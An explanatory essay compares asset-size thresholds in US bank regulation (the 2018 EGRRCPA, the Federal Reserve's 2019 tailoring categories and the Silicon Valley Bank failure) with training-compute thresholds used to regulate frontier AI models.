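# Asset-size thresholds in bank reporting and compute thresholds in AI reporting

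## What are these thresholds, and why do regulators use them?

Asset-size thresholds and compute thresholds are fixed numbers that laws and rules use to determine which banks and which developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have extra duties to the authorities. These duties range from filing longer reports to running safety tests and holding emergency reserves. For banks in the United States, the number is total assets in dollars, and a 2018 law and a 2019 rule raised the main thresholds. For AI models, the number is training compute, the count of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union sets its compute threshold at 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), while California and New York set theirs at 10^26, ten times as high (Sexton, 2026, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*).

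### Proxies and their errors

Bank supervisors want to know whether a bank could fail and take others down with it, and AI regulators want to know whether a model could, for example, help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. Both risks are hard to measure directly, so lawmakers use a proxy, which is something easy to measure that tends to rise with the risk, such as a bank's assets in dollars or the number of operations used to train a model. The threshold is the level of the proxy at which a rule begins to apply.

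No proxy tracks danger perfectly, so a threshold will misclassify some banks and models. Under-inclusion occurs when a dangerous bank or model falls below the threshold and escapes the duties. With a $100 billion threshold, for example, a bank with $90 billion in assets would have no extra duties even if it depended on a few thousand corporate depositors who could all withdraw on the same afternoon. Over-inclusion occurs when a harmless bank or model falls above the threshold and bears the duties. With a threshold of 10^25 operations, a developer that used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a badly designed model on poor data would bear the duties even if the model were weaker than ones already free on the internet. Moving the threshold up or down reduces one error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better proxy or a second measure.

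Lawmakers accept these errors because a single number is easy to apply. A firm can work out for itself whether the rule covers it, an official can easily check the answer, and neither has to argue in court about the meaning of "risky". Firms far below the threshold spend almost nothing on compliance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which made the fullest early case for compute thresholds, points to similar thresholds in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and does the thorough assessment only if it does. The paper also cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which relies on user counts, an available but poor measure of harm, and requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic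 risks they create.

### Total assets

A bank's assets are what it owns and what others owe it, such as loans to households and companies, government bonds, cash, and buildings. Deposits are liabilities, because the bank owes them to its customers. Most large US banks belong to a bank holding company, a parent company that controls one or more banks and often other financial businesses. The thresholds generally apply to the parent's total consolidated assets, which are the assets of the whole group minus what its parts owe one another.

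Regulators take the figure from a regulatory report, a standard set of financial tables that a firm must file on a fixed timetable. For larger groups, the main one is the *Consolidated Financial Statements for Holding Companies*, or form FR Y-9C, from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which supervises these groups. It is a 73-page quarterly return for groups with $3 billion or more in total consolidated assets. The Federal Reserve's catalogue entry for the data, *Consolidated Financial Statements for Bank Holding Companies, Parent Company Only Financial Statements*, gives the purpose as spotting emerging financial risks and monitoring whether the groups are sound. The Federal Reserve raised the filing threshold from $150 million to $500 million in March 2006, and it is now $3 billion. Federal Reserve instructions have long required financial statements from holding companies of every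 size, apart from specific exemptions, with the amount of detail depending on size.

Larger banking groups face heavier duties than filing reports, including stress tests. In a stress test, regulators describe a hypothetical severe downturn, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and they or the bank estimate how much the bank would lose and how much capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses) it would have left. If a bank starts with $10 billion of capital and would lose $7 billion in the scenario, regulators check whether the remaining $3 billion meets the required minimum.

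The liquidity coverage ratio concerns cash. A bank must hold enough easily sold assets to meet 30 days of outflows under stress:

easily sold assets ÷ net outflows over 30 stressed days ≥ 100%

A bank that could have net outflows of $20 billion in such a month therefore needs at least $20 billion in cash, government bonds and similar holdings. The two duties address different weaknesses, since a bank can have ample capital and still run out of cash to repay depositors.

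The first reason to use assets as the proxy is that banking groups already report them in the accounts they prepare for investors and lenders. A group would have to falsify its books to understate its size, and outside auditors examine the annual accounts. The chief financial officer must also sign and attest the quarterly return, according to the form in BNY's *Consolidated Financial Statements for Holding Companies*. Directors and senior managers are responsible for the controls behind the numbers, according to the notes on Northern Trust's *Consolidated Financial Statements for Holding Companies* for 30 June 2026.

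Size also matters in its own right, because a large bank's failure harms other banks and businesses. Banks that lent to it take losses. A forced sale of its bonds and loans lowers the value of the same assets held by others, and depositors at similar-looking banks withdraw their money. Businesses that relied on it for credit have to find another lender during the turmoil. These effects tend to grow with the size of the bank's balance sheet.

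Total assets are a much weaker guide to how likely a failure is. Two banking groups could each have $120 billion in assets, one holding government bills that mature in three months and the other holding thirty-year bonds, whose market price drops sharply when interest rates rise. The expected harm is roughly the chance of failure multiplied by the damage it would cause, and an asset threshold mostly captures the damage.

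### Training compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. People often confuse this total with chip speed. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's operations per second to the car's speed, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, which performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. One A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 operations, which is why developers use thousands of chips at once.

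For language models there is a simple estimate, which the European Commission (2025) gives in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of training tokens (the short pieces of text the model processes during training). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which adds four.

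Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's threshold of 10^26, so on these numbers alone its developer would have duties in the EU but not in California. Because the formula is a simple product, compute rises in proportion to the number of training tokens. With the same number of parameters, the model would reach 10^26 at about 42 trillion tokens and fall below 10^25 at about 4 trillion.

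The formula suits "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. Developers can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The Commission's example assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves 50% of it. On those assumptions, the model above needs about 20 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for twelve weeks. The Commission accepts any method as long as the provider judges the result accurate to within 30%. For this model, that means between 2.5 and 4.7 × 10^25 operations, and the model stays on the same side of each threshold throughout that range.

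People disagree more about what to count than about the arithmetic. The formula as worked here covers pre-training, the first large pass over text. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good attempts. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because post-training used little compute at the time, usually around 1% of the pre-training figure and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. The EU counts cumulatively, so if a developer has a model write 100 practice texts and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts toward the total, unless the texts are publicly accessible. The EU excludes compute used for safety evaluations, failed experiments and training a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one.

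The argument for leaving post-training out is weaker now than when the EU drafted its AI Act. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute at that time, but developers now rely heavily on reasoning post-training, synthetic data and other methods that can use a lot of compute. If post-training used as much compute as pre-training, the model in the example would total 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a developer who reported only 6 × P × D would report half of that.

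### The case for compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, which is true of hardly any other measure of an AI model. Developers have to budget for thousands of chips over months, so they plan the number of parameters, tokens and chips in advance. A regulator can therefore learn about a model early enough to ask for protection against theft of the weights (the file of finished parameters), or for tests before release. Test scores are available only later, and user numbers later still. Outsiders can also check the compute figure, because the company that rents out the chips knows how many ran and for how long. It can confirm the figure without seeing the training data or the model's design.

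Compute is also expensive, so thresholds based on it exclude small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate hardware costs of about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. Their estimate assumes a rental price they call optimistic and leaves out staff and earlier experiments. At that rate, the example model would cost about $25 million. University laboratories and most start-ups do not spend that much on one training run.

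A compute threshold is useful only if compute is connected with risk. Heim and Koessler describe that connection as a chain. More compute lowers a model's loss, which is the error it makes when predicting text. Researchers have measured this relationship many times and call it a scaling law. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, meaning better performance on real tasks. Greater capability tends to go with greater risk, because a more capable model can help criminals more and because more people come to depend on it. Each link is imperfect, which weakens the overall connection between compute and risk. If each link had a correlation of 0.8, with independent errors, compute and risk would have a correlation of about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Those figures are invented, and nobody has measured the link between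 capability and risk. It depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well hospitals, banks and governments defend themselves, and neither can be determined from how the model was trained.

Pre-training loss has become a weaker guide to capability since 2024. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, published figures that Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarises. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The test settings varied, so small gaps may mean little. Still, a regulator who looked only at pre-training would have seen three nearly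 identical models. Counting all training compute might have shown some of the difference, which is a good reason to prefer the EU's wider count.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler knew that compute is only loosely linked to risk, and they built their argument around that. They were partly answering Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who had questioned compute as a proxy for risk and warned that thresholds based on it could soon be obsolete. They replied that the quality of a proxy limits the duties a regulator may base on it. A crude measure can justify a light duty that is easy to undo, but burdensome and final duties need a measure closer to the risk itself.

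Suppose notifying the regulator costs a developer $100,000 and, if the model is dangerous, prevents $10 million in expected harm to the public. The requirement is worth its cost even if only one in a hundred models above the threshold is dangerous. If the requirement is instead a set of safeguards that costs $5 million and prevents the same harm, it is worth its cost only if at least half the models above the threshold are dangerous. A compute threshold can't identify dangerous models that accurately.

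Heim and Koessler therefore propose using compute as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses the threshold would have to notify the authorities, test what the model can do and assess the risks. The test results, rather than the compute figure, would then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. Heim and Koessler allow some precautions at the first stage, such as security against theft, provided the developer may drop them once tests show that the model does not need them. They would not use the filter for many other problems, such as copyright infringement, which can arise with a model of any size, or discrimination in hiring, which depends on how an employer uses the software. Pistillo and colleagues, including Heim, reach the same position and call the threshold a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny.

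I find that much of the scheme persuasive for models above the line.

A compute threshold can miss dangerous models, and later tests don't correct this error because a model below the threshold never reaches them. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, the tests can show that it is harmless, and its developer can then be released from the extra requirements. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks and leave them partly to other laws. The EU goes further and lets officials designate a model below the threshold as subject to the stricter rules. Without such a power, regulators have to set the threshold low enough to catch nearly every model that matters, which is practical because filing a notice places little burden on developers.

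Thresholds in bank law can trigger more than reporting. A banking group that crosses an asset threshold may automatically have to hold more liquid assets or face more demanding stress tests, without a separate finding that it is risky. Supervisors can use such a blunt rule partly because they look at the group again every quarter. Total assets track an institution's size over time, so a bank that grows from $90 billion to $110 billion crosses a $100 billion threshold without launching anything new, and one that shrinks can fall back below it.

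Training compute describes one model at one point in time. The count stops when training ends, but the developer keeps connecting the model to new tools and selling it to new customers. Pistillo and colleagues note that the compute spent on running a widely used model can eventually exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude, and this later compute is not counted. Training compute also doesn't describe the company as a whole, which may own a dozen models that each fall below the threshold and secure all of them poorly.

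## What did the 2018 law and the 2019 rule change for US banks?

Before 2018, how much extra scrutiny a US bank faced depended largely on two asset thresholds in the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. A bank with more than $10 billion in assets had to run its own stress test every year. A bank holding company with $50 billion or more had to meet "enhanced prudential standards", which were stricter requirements on capital planning, cash reserves, risk management and lending to any one borrower. It ran its own stress test twice a year, and the Federal Reserve also tested it annually. Lawmakers wanted these standards mainly to limit the damage a large firm's failure can do to the rest of the financial system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *S. 2155 and Enhanced Regulation for Large Banks*.

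### The thresholds Congress moved

Congress raised both thresholds in the *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act* (EGRRCPA), which became law on 24 May 2018. Most of the changes for larger banks are in section 401, which amends Dodd-Frank mainly by replacing one dollar figure with another.

| Duty | Threshold before the 2018 law | Threshold after it |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced standards in general | $50 billion | $250 billion, or $100 billion where the Federal Reserve so decides |
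| Stress test run by the Federal Reserve | $50 billion, every year | $250 billion, every year; $100 billion to $250 billion, "periodic" |
| Stress test run by the bank | More than $10 billion, every year; $50 billion, twice a year | $250 billion, "periodic" |
| Risk committee at a publicly traded group | $10 billion | $50 billion |

The 2018 law also removed the adverse scenario from the stress tests run by banks and the Federal Reserve, leaving the baseline and severely adverse scenarios.

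Banking groups below $100 billion got relief on the day the law passed. For larger groups the changes took effect 18 months later, in November 2019, which gave the Federal Reserve time to decide how to treat those between $100 billion and $250 billion. Section 401 lets it apply any of the enhanced standards to groups in that range if it finds the standard appropriate either for protecting the financial system or for keeping the group itself sound. It must also consider the group's capital structure, riskiness, complexity, activities and size. The power is broad because either purpose is enough, so the Federal Reserve does not have to show that a $120 billion bank could bring down others. It can act by a rule covering a whole class of banks or by an order aimed at one, which amounts to a power of designation. Section 401 contains no such power for groups below $100 billion, although it leaves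 the ordinary authority of bank examiners intact.

Section 205 reduced reporting for much smaller banks. It covers the call report, the quarterly statement of condition that each insured bank files (the parent company files the separate FR Y-9C). The section required regulators to accept a shorter version in the first and third quarters from banks that have less than $5 billion in assets and meet any other criteria the regulators set. For items that appear only in the full version, supervisors therefore get data from these banks twice a year instead of four times.

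### The four categories

The Federal Reserve proposed its rule for the larger groups in October 2018 and adopted it a year later. *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019) is usually called the tailoring rule, where tailoring means setting bank rules by size and risk. It sorts every US banking group with $100 billion or more in assets into one of four categories. Foreign banks fall into the lower three according to the size and risk of their US operations. A companion rule from the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, summarised in the OCC's *Bulletin 2019-52* (2019), uses the same categories for capital and liquidity requirements. The table combines the two rules as adopted.

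| | Category I | Category II | Category III | Category IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | No asset threshold; US banks of global systemic importance | $700 billion or more | $250 billion or more | $100 billion or more |
| Other ways in, for groups with at least $100 billion | A score of 130 or more for systemic importance | $75 billion in cross-border activity | $75 billion in short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure | None |
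| Stress test by the Federal Reserve | Every year | Every year | Every year | Every two years |
| Stress test by the bank, with published results | Every year | Every year | Every two years | None |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Full | Full | Full with $75 billion or more in short-term wholesale funding; otherwise 85% | 70% with $50 billion or more in short-term wholesale funding; otherwise none |
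| Detailed liquidity report (FR 2052a) | Daily | Daily | Daily with $75 billion or more in short-term wholesale funding; otherwise monthly | Monthly |
| Unrealised securities losses | Reduce capital | Reduce capital | Bank may leave them out | Bank may leave them out |

The 2019 rule still sorts banks mainly by size. The Federal Reserve defended size as a simple measure that also indicates complexity, citing a correlation of over 90% between banks' total assets and their trading assets from 2005 to 2018. It also relied on a staff study of how bank failures affect the economy. The staff estimated that stress at one bank with $100 billion in deposits would cut quarterly growth in national output by about 107%, while stress at five banks with $20 billion each would cut it by about 22%. If growth would otherwise have been 2%, it would fall to slightly below zero in the first case and to about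 1.6% in the second. One commenter objected that the study used a flawed measure of bank stress and did not control well enough for other causes of a downturn. The Federal Reserve kept the estimate and pointed to other research that links size with systemic risk.

The other four indicators are meant to pick out groups that are riskier than their size suggests. Cross-border activity is the sum of a group's claims on parties abroad and its debts to them. A group with a lot of it has to manage cash under several legal systems, and national restrictions may stop it from moving money where it is needed. Short-term wholesale funding is money due within a year, mostly from financial firms and other large lenders, who tend to withdraw quickly after bad news. The measure is a 12-month average that gives more weight to the funding lenders are most likely to withdraw.

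Nonbank assets are those held in subsidiaries such as brokerages, which may face lighter supervision than banks. Wachovia, a US bank that nearly failed in 2008, had $162 billion in nonbank assets. Off-balance-sheet exposure consists largely of promises, such as credit lines that companies have arranged but not yet used. Companies drew on these lines during the financial crisis, so banks had to fund new loans when cash was scarce.

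All four indicators have the same $75 billion threshold. That is 30% of total assets for a group with $250 billion and 75% for one with $100 billion, so the Federal Reserve reasoned that any group in this range that reached the threshold had a substantial concentration of the risk in question. One indicator is enough, so a $130 billion group with $80 billion in nonbank assets goes into Category III even if it has hardly any wholesale funding and no business abroad.

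The method is less effective at catching a group with moderate readings on every indicator. A $240 billion group with $70 billion under each of the four indicators stays in Category IV, the lightest tier. The Federal Reserve had asked for views on a single combined score, like the one it uses to identify global systemically important banks, and a commenter suggested a weighted average of the indicators. Either could have caught such a group. Most commenters preferred separate indicators as simpler and more transparent, and the Federal Reserve agreed. It also argued that one high reading should be enough to justify stricter standards, and that an average could obscure that reading.

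None of the indicators shows whether a bank has put short-term money into long-term assets. Some commenters asked the Federal Reserve to adjust the wholesale funding indicator for this, so that it would be lower for banks whose assets also mature soon. The Federal Reserve refused because it is hard to trace money from a particular debt to a particular asset, and noted that the liquidity coverage ratio and a proposed rule on stable funding already account for the maturity of assets. But a Category IV group with less than $50 billion in short-term wholesale funding does not have to meet the liquidity coverage ratio. At such a group, the mismatch had to be caught by examiners or through the bank's internal tests, a weakness that mattered when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023.

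### What the lighter duties look like

The reduced versions of the liquidity coverage ratio scale down the outflows a bank must cover. A bank with net outflows of $20 billion in a stressed month needs $17 billion in easily sold assets at 85% and $14 billion at 70%. Before the rule, the full ratio applied to groups with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, and a lighter version applied to groups with between $50 billion and $250 billion in assets. Most groups in Category IV had been subject to the lighter version and no longer have to meet the ratio.

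Category IV groups still had to hold a liquidity buffer based on their own stress tests. In these tests, a bank projects its cash needs in a crisis, and its buffer must cover them for 30 days. The 2019 rule let these groups run the tests quarterly instead of monthly and calculate their collateral positions monthly instead of weekly. Banks design the scenarios for their own tests, whereas regulators fix the outflow rates in the liquidity coverage ratio, so the change left more to the banks' judgement.

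Supervisors use FR 2052a to track a bank's cash, including detailed data on its sources of funding and expected payments. The Federal Reserve estimated that each monthly filing takes 120 hours of staff time and each daily filing takes 220. Over a year, a monthly filer spends 1,440 hours and a daily filer 55,000, roughly the work of one employee compared with more than 25. Most groups in Category IV already filed monthly before 2019, so the rule did not reduce their work on this report much. Groups below $100 billion no longer had to file, but several larger ones moved from monthly to daily filing. The Federal Reserve expected six fewer filers in total but 205,600 more hours of work a year.

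Category IV groups have ten days after the end of each month to send in their report, so the supervisor's most recent figures are about 40 days old just before a new report arrives. The Federal Reserve accepted this because these banks generally had steadier funding, although it wrote in the same rule that "Liquidity stresses can materialize rapidly for banking organizations of all sizes". Supervisors can ask a bank for figures between reports, but only if they have a reason to.

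The last row of the table covers bonds that have lost value but that the bank has not sold. Suppose a bank buys $10 billion of government bonds, classes them as available for sale, and sees their market price fall to $9 billion. In Category I or II, the $1 billion loss reduces the capital the bank reports to regulators, before any tax effect. A bank in Category III or IV can choose to leave the loss out until it sells the bonds. Mondaq's *FRB Provides FAQs for Applying Prudential Standards to Large Banks* reports that the Federal Reserve answered banks' questions about when to make this choice. Most banks with less than $250 billion in assets already had the option, so the 2019 change mattered mainly for those with between $250 billion and $700 billion. If a bank classes bonds as held to maturity, a fall in their market price does not reduce its regulatory capital in any category.

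After 2019, large savings and loan holding companies, which own savings institutions instead of commercial banks, had to take part in the Federal Reserve's stress tests and hold a liquidity buffer for the first time. The Federal Reserve reasoned that they did much the same business as large bank holding companies and ran similar risks.

### When a bank changes category

A bank moves into a stricter category when its average assets over the past four quarters reach the threshold. It must meet the new requirements by the first day of the second quarter after the change. The Federal Reserve chose an average so that a brief jump in assets, such as when a customer deposits a large sum for a few weeks, would not change a bank's category.

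For a bank that is growing quickly, the average causes a delay. Take a bank that reports these total assets:

| Quarter ending | Total assets | Average of the past four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| March | $80 billion | |
| June | $92 billion | |
| September | $104 billion | |
| December | $116 billion | $98 billion |
| March | $128 billion | $110 billion |

The bank has more than $100 billion in assets by the end of September but does not enter Category IV until the following March, when the average passes the threshold. It then has until 1 July to comply. By that date it has been above $100 billion for at least nine months and, if it has kept growing at the same pace, has about $140 billion in assets.

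Moving to a lighter category is harder. A bank must report figures below the threshold in each of the past four quarters. A bank with assets of $101 billion, $97 billion, $96 billion and $95 billion stays in Category IV because of the first quarter, even though its average is about $97 billion. The same method applies to the other indicators.

Some commenters wanted at least 18 months to prepare for a stricter category, and some wanted the Federal Reserve to be able to overlook a temporary rise above a threshold. The Federal Reserve turned down both requests. It rejected the second because case-by-case exceptions would make the system less predictable and weaken banks' reasons to manage their risks over the long term. But it kept its general authority to impose tougher requirements on an individual bank.

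### What Congress required and what the Federal Reserve chose

In the 2018 law, Congress itself exempted banking groups with less than $100 billion in assets from the enhanced standards immediately, except that publicly traded groups with $50 billion or more still needed a risk committee. The Federal Reserve announced in July 2018 that it would stop enforcing the old requirements, and the 2019 rule updated the text of the regulations to match.

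For banking groups with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, Congress required little beyond the risk committee and a periodic stress test by the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve chose to keep the liquidity buffer, the internal liquidity tests and the monthly FR 2052a report. It set the periodic stress test at every two years, though a yearly test would also have satisfied the law. Congress ended the requirement that these groups run their own stress tests, but the Federal Reserve could have used its new discretion to restore it.

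Some commenters argued that the law did not require the Federal Reserve to change anything for groups above $100 billion. Others thought Congress had meant to exempt nearly every group below $250 billion, and that the Federal Reserve could impose standards only on a group that showed some risk other than size. The Federal Reserve answered that the law lists size as one of the factors to consider and allows it to act by category. The text supports that reading and leaves the Federal Reserve free to be stricter or more lenient for groups between $100 billion and $250 billion, so the law alone does not explain the content of Category IV.

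Congress left the enhanced standards in place for banks with more than $250 billion in assets. Its main change for these banks was to replace "may" with "shall" in the instruction to differentiate among them. Supporters of the rule could cite "shall" as a mandate to treat a $300 billion bank differently from a $2 trillion one, but the instruction does not specify which requirements to relax or by how much. The law's only instruction on the liquidity coverage ratio, in section 403, was to count certain municipal bonds as easily sold assets. Regulators themselves chose the 85% ratio for Category III and the wider freedom to leave out unrealised losses. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2018), Jerome Powell, then its chair, described the proposals as applying the discretion Congress had granted, and tied Congress's instruction specifically to firms with less than $250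 billion in assets.

### The arguments at the time

The case for tailoring starts from the view that Congress and regulators overcorrected after the 2008 crisis. The Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (P.L. 115-174)* (2018) attributes this view to some observers, who thought certain rules placed an undue burden on banks. Mid-sized lenders were paying for stress-testing teams and reporting systems to meet requirements that regulators had designed for far more complicated institutions. *Opening Statement by Vice Chair for Supervision Randal K. Quarles* (2019) says the aim was to tie requirements more closely to underlying risks without losing the resilience banks had gained since the crisis.

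There is good evidence that mid-sized banks differ from the largest. The Federal Reserve scores a bank's complexity by its derivatives, hard-to-value assets, and securities held for trading or sale. In the second quarter of 2019, the average score was 104.7 for US global systemically important banks, 12.0 for other banks above $250 billion, 3.5 for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, and 0.4 for those between $50 billion and $100 billion. A typical Category IV bank therefore scored about a thirtieth as high as the systemically important banks, but nearly nine times as high as banks in the size band below it. These figures support a lighter tier for Category IV banks and give some support to keeping them under enhanced standards. The scores, like total assets, are a weaker guide to how likely a bank is to fail.

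The Federal Reserve predicted that compliance costs would fall with "minimal effects" on the safety of banks and the stability of the financial system. Its impact assessment for the tailoring rule describes the savings but gives no dollar figure. The Federal Reserve expected banks to keep roughly the same liquidity buffers, and observed that the groups no longer covered by the regime held far more liquid assets than the old rules required. That was a reasonable description of 2019, but a bank can run down a surplus in later years, and a requirement matters most when managers would otherwise choose to do so.

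Lael Brainard, a governor of the Federal Reserve, voted against both the proposal and the final rule, which passed by four votes to one, according to SIFMA's *Federal Reserve Open Meeting on Tailoring and Resolution Planning* (2019). In *Statement on Proposals to Modify Enhanced Prudential Standards for Large Banking Organizations*, Brainard (2018) wrote that she had hoped to support easing requirements for simpler banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, in line with the new law. She objected that the proposals also loosened requirements for banks with $250 billion to $700 billion, which Congress had not asked for. She said this raised the risk that taxpayers would again have to pay for a bank's failure, in remarks quoted in regreport.info's *Fed proposes revised standards, capital requirements for big banks; Brainard dissents* (2018).

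A year later, Brainard's argument was more about timing. In *Statement by Governor Lael Brainard* (2019), she argued that the post-crisis safeguards had not been through a full economic cycle, including a recession, so nobody knew how much of the protection was surplus. Large banks were profitable and lending freely, and she saw little benefit that would justify the added risk. She singled out the 15% cut in the liquidity coverage ratio. According to regreport.info's *Fed adopts three rules* (2019), she added at the meeting that capital was already falling because many of the largest banks planned to pay shareholders more than they earned.

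The timing argument is hard to answer because the two sides were comparing different kinds of cost. Banks pay for compliance every year, so a lighter rule saves them money immediately. A liquidity or capital requirement helps mostly in a crisis, so it looks wasteful in calm periods. Supporters of the lighter rule could reply that waiting for a recession might have meant years of unnecessary expense for banks that posed little danger, and that supervisors would still examine those banks in the meantime.

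Warnings about Category IV came more from outside the Federal Reserve. Some commenters said a two-year stress-test cycle would let banks take on extra risk in the years without a test and leave investors with less information. Others opposed any loosening of the liquidity standards for these banks. The Federal Reserve replied that it would keep reviewing the banks' capital between tests and could order more frequent tests if a bank's risks justified them. Both safeguards depended on supervisors noticing a problem and acting on it, whereas the annual test had applied automatically.

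## Did the higher bank thresholds hide Silicon Valley Bank's risks?

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank for technology start-ups and their investors, had about $50 billion in assets at the start of 2018 and about $212 billion when it failed in March 2023. It grew through most of the range of asset sizes for which the 2018 law and the 2019 rule had eased requirements. On 8 March 2023 its parent company announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, when California's banking regulator closed the bank.

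The higher thresholds delayed some warnings and reduced the attention examiners paid to SVB while it was growing fastest. They did not hide its main weaknesses, which Federal Reserve staff had described in writing well before the run. Some of the requirements SVB was exempt from would not have revealed those weaknesses anyway.

The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) identifies two weaknesses as the most important. About 94% of SVB's deposits were above the limit for deposit insurance, and they came from a close-knit group of start-ups and venture capital firms that could all withdraw their money at once. The bank had also put much of this money into long-term government and mortgage bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December. Neither problem can be detected from a bank's total assets.

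### When SVB's duties began

The Federal Reserve (2023) published its review of the failure on 28 April 2023, seven weeks after the bank closed. Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, led the review. The dates below come from that review and the inspector general's report. Some asset figures are for the bank and some are for its parent, but the bank held more than 98% of the group's assets.

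| Date | Total assets | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2018 | Just over $50 billion | SVB reaches the old threshold for enhanced standards |
| July 2018 | | The Federal Reserve raises its threshold for large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion |
| December 2020 | $113 billion | SVB first exceeds $100 billion |
| June 2021 | About $161 billion | Its four-quarter average passes $100 billion and it enters Category IV |
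| January 2022 | $209 billion (December 2021) | It starts filing the monthly liquidity report, FR 2052a |
| July 2022 | $211 billion (August 2022) | It must run internal liquidity stress tests and hold a buffer |
| March 2023 | About $212 billion | It fails |
| October 2023 | | The 70% liquidity coverage ratio would have applied |
| 2024 | | Its first Federal Reserve stress test was due |

Averaging accounts for six months of the delay, during which SVB added nearly $50 billion in assets while legally remaining below the threshold. SVB then had about another year to meet the liquidity requirements, longer than a group gets when it moves between categories. By the time it had to hold a liquidity buffer, SVB had been above $100 billion for about a year and a half and had nearly doubled in size.

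SVB's first stress test was due in 2024 for a different reason. A group that crosses the threshold by 30 September must comply from 1 January of the second year after that, which for SVB meant January 2023. The Federal Reserve tests Category IV groups only in even-numbered years, so SVB's first test was due the year after.

Testing banks every year instead of every two years would still have been too late for SVB. SVB would have joined the 2023 round, and banks learn their capital requirements from that round by 30 June, more than three months after SVB failed. Averaging assets did not cause the delay either, since a bank that crossed the threshold in December 2020 would have missed that year's September cut-off anyway. Testing SVB earlier would have required a shorter phase-in or a lower threshold.

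The lower threshold is the easier case to examine, because it had existed until 2018. The Federal Reserve worked out what SVB would have owed if neither the 2018 law nor the 2019 rule had changed anything:

| Duty | Start under the earlier rules | What happened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed stress-test data (FR Y-14) | 2018 | Began in 2021 |
| First capital plan | April 2019 | April 2022 |
| Plan for winding up the holding company | From July 2019 | Not required |
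| Stress test by the Federal Reserve | 2020, then every year | First due in 2024 |
| Stress test by the bank | Twice a year | Not required after 2018 |
| Unrealised losses on bonds available for sale | Reduce capital from 2021 | Bank could leave them out |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Full, because of foreign exposure | None before the failure |

The counterfactual assumes that SVB would have grown the same way under stricter rules. The Federal Reserve warned that the bank might instead have limited its size or its foreign business to avoid those rules.

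### Stress tests

Under the earlier rules, the Federal Reserve would have tested SVB in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The bank would have had to defend its capital planning to outside examiners for three years before the run, and weak results would have raised the capital it had to hold.

But the tests would have missed SVB's exposure to rising interest rates, because their scenarios assumed low rates. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* points out that interest rates on US government bonds fell to very low levels in the severely adverse scenario for 2022. The 2020 and 2021 scenarios likewise combined a deep recession with low rates. Existing bonds gain value when rates fall. If a bank holds $10 billion of bonds whose price moves about 6% for each percentage point change in rates, a one-point fall produces a paper gain of about $600 million.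 SVB's bond portfolio would therefore have looked like a source of strength in all three years' tests, even though it was actually losing value in 2022.

The Federal Reserve could have written a scenario with rising interest rates, and the "adverse" scenario that the 2018 law removed would have been an obvious place for one. But the old law did not require a rise in rates, and neither does the new one. The higher threshold meant that SVB missed a stress test, but that test might not have covered rising rates.

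Stress tests run by the bank itself might have revealed more. SVB ran one every year from 2014 to 2018 and stopped when the law no longer required it. Under the earlier rules, it would have had to run two a year and include scenarios built around its business, such as a slump in venture capital together with rising interest rates. The Federal Reserve thinks these tests might have helped the bank see its risks.

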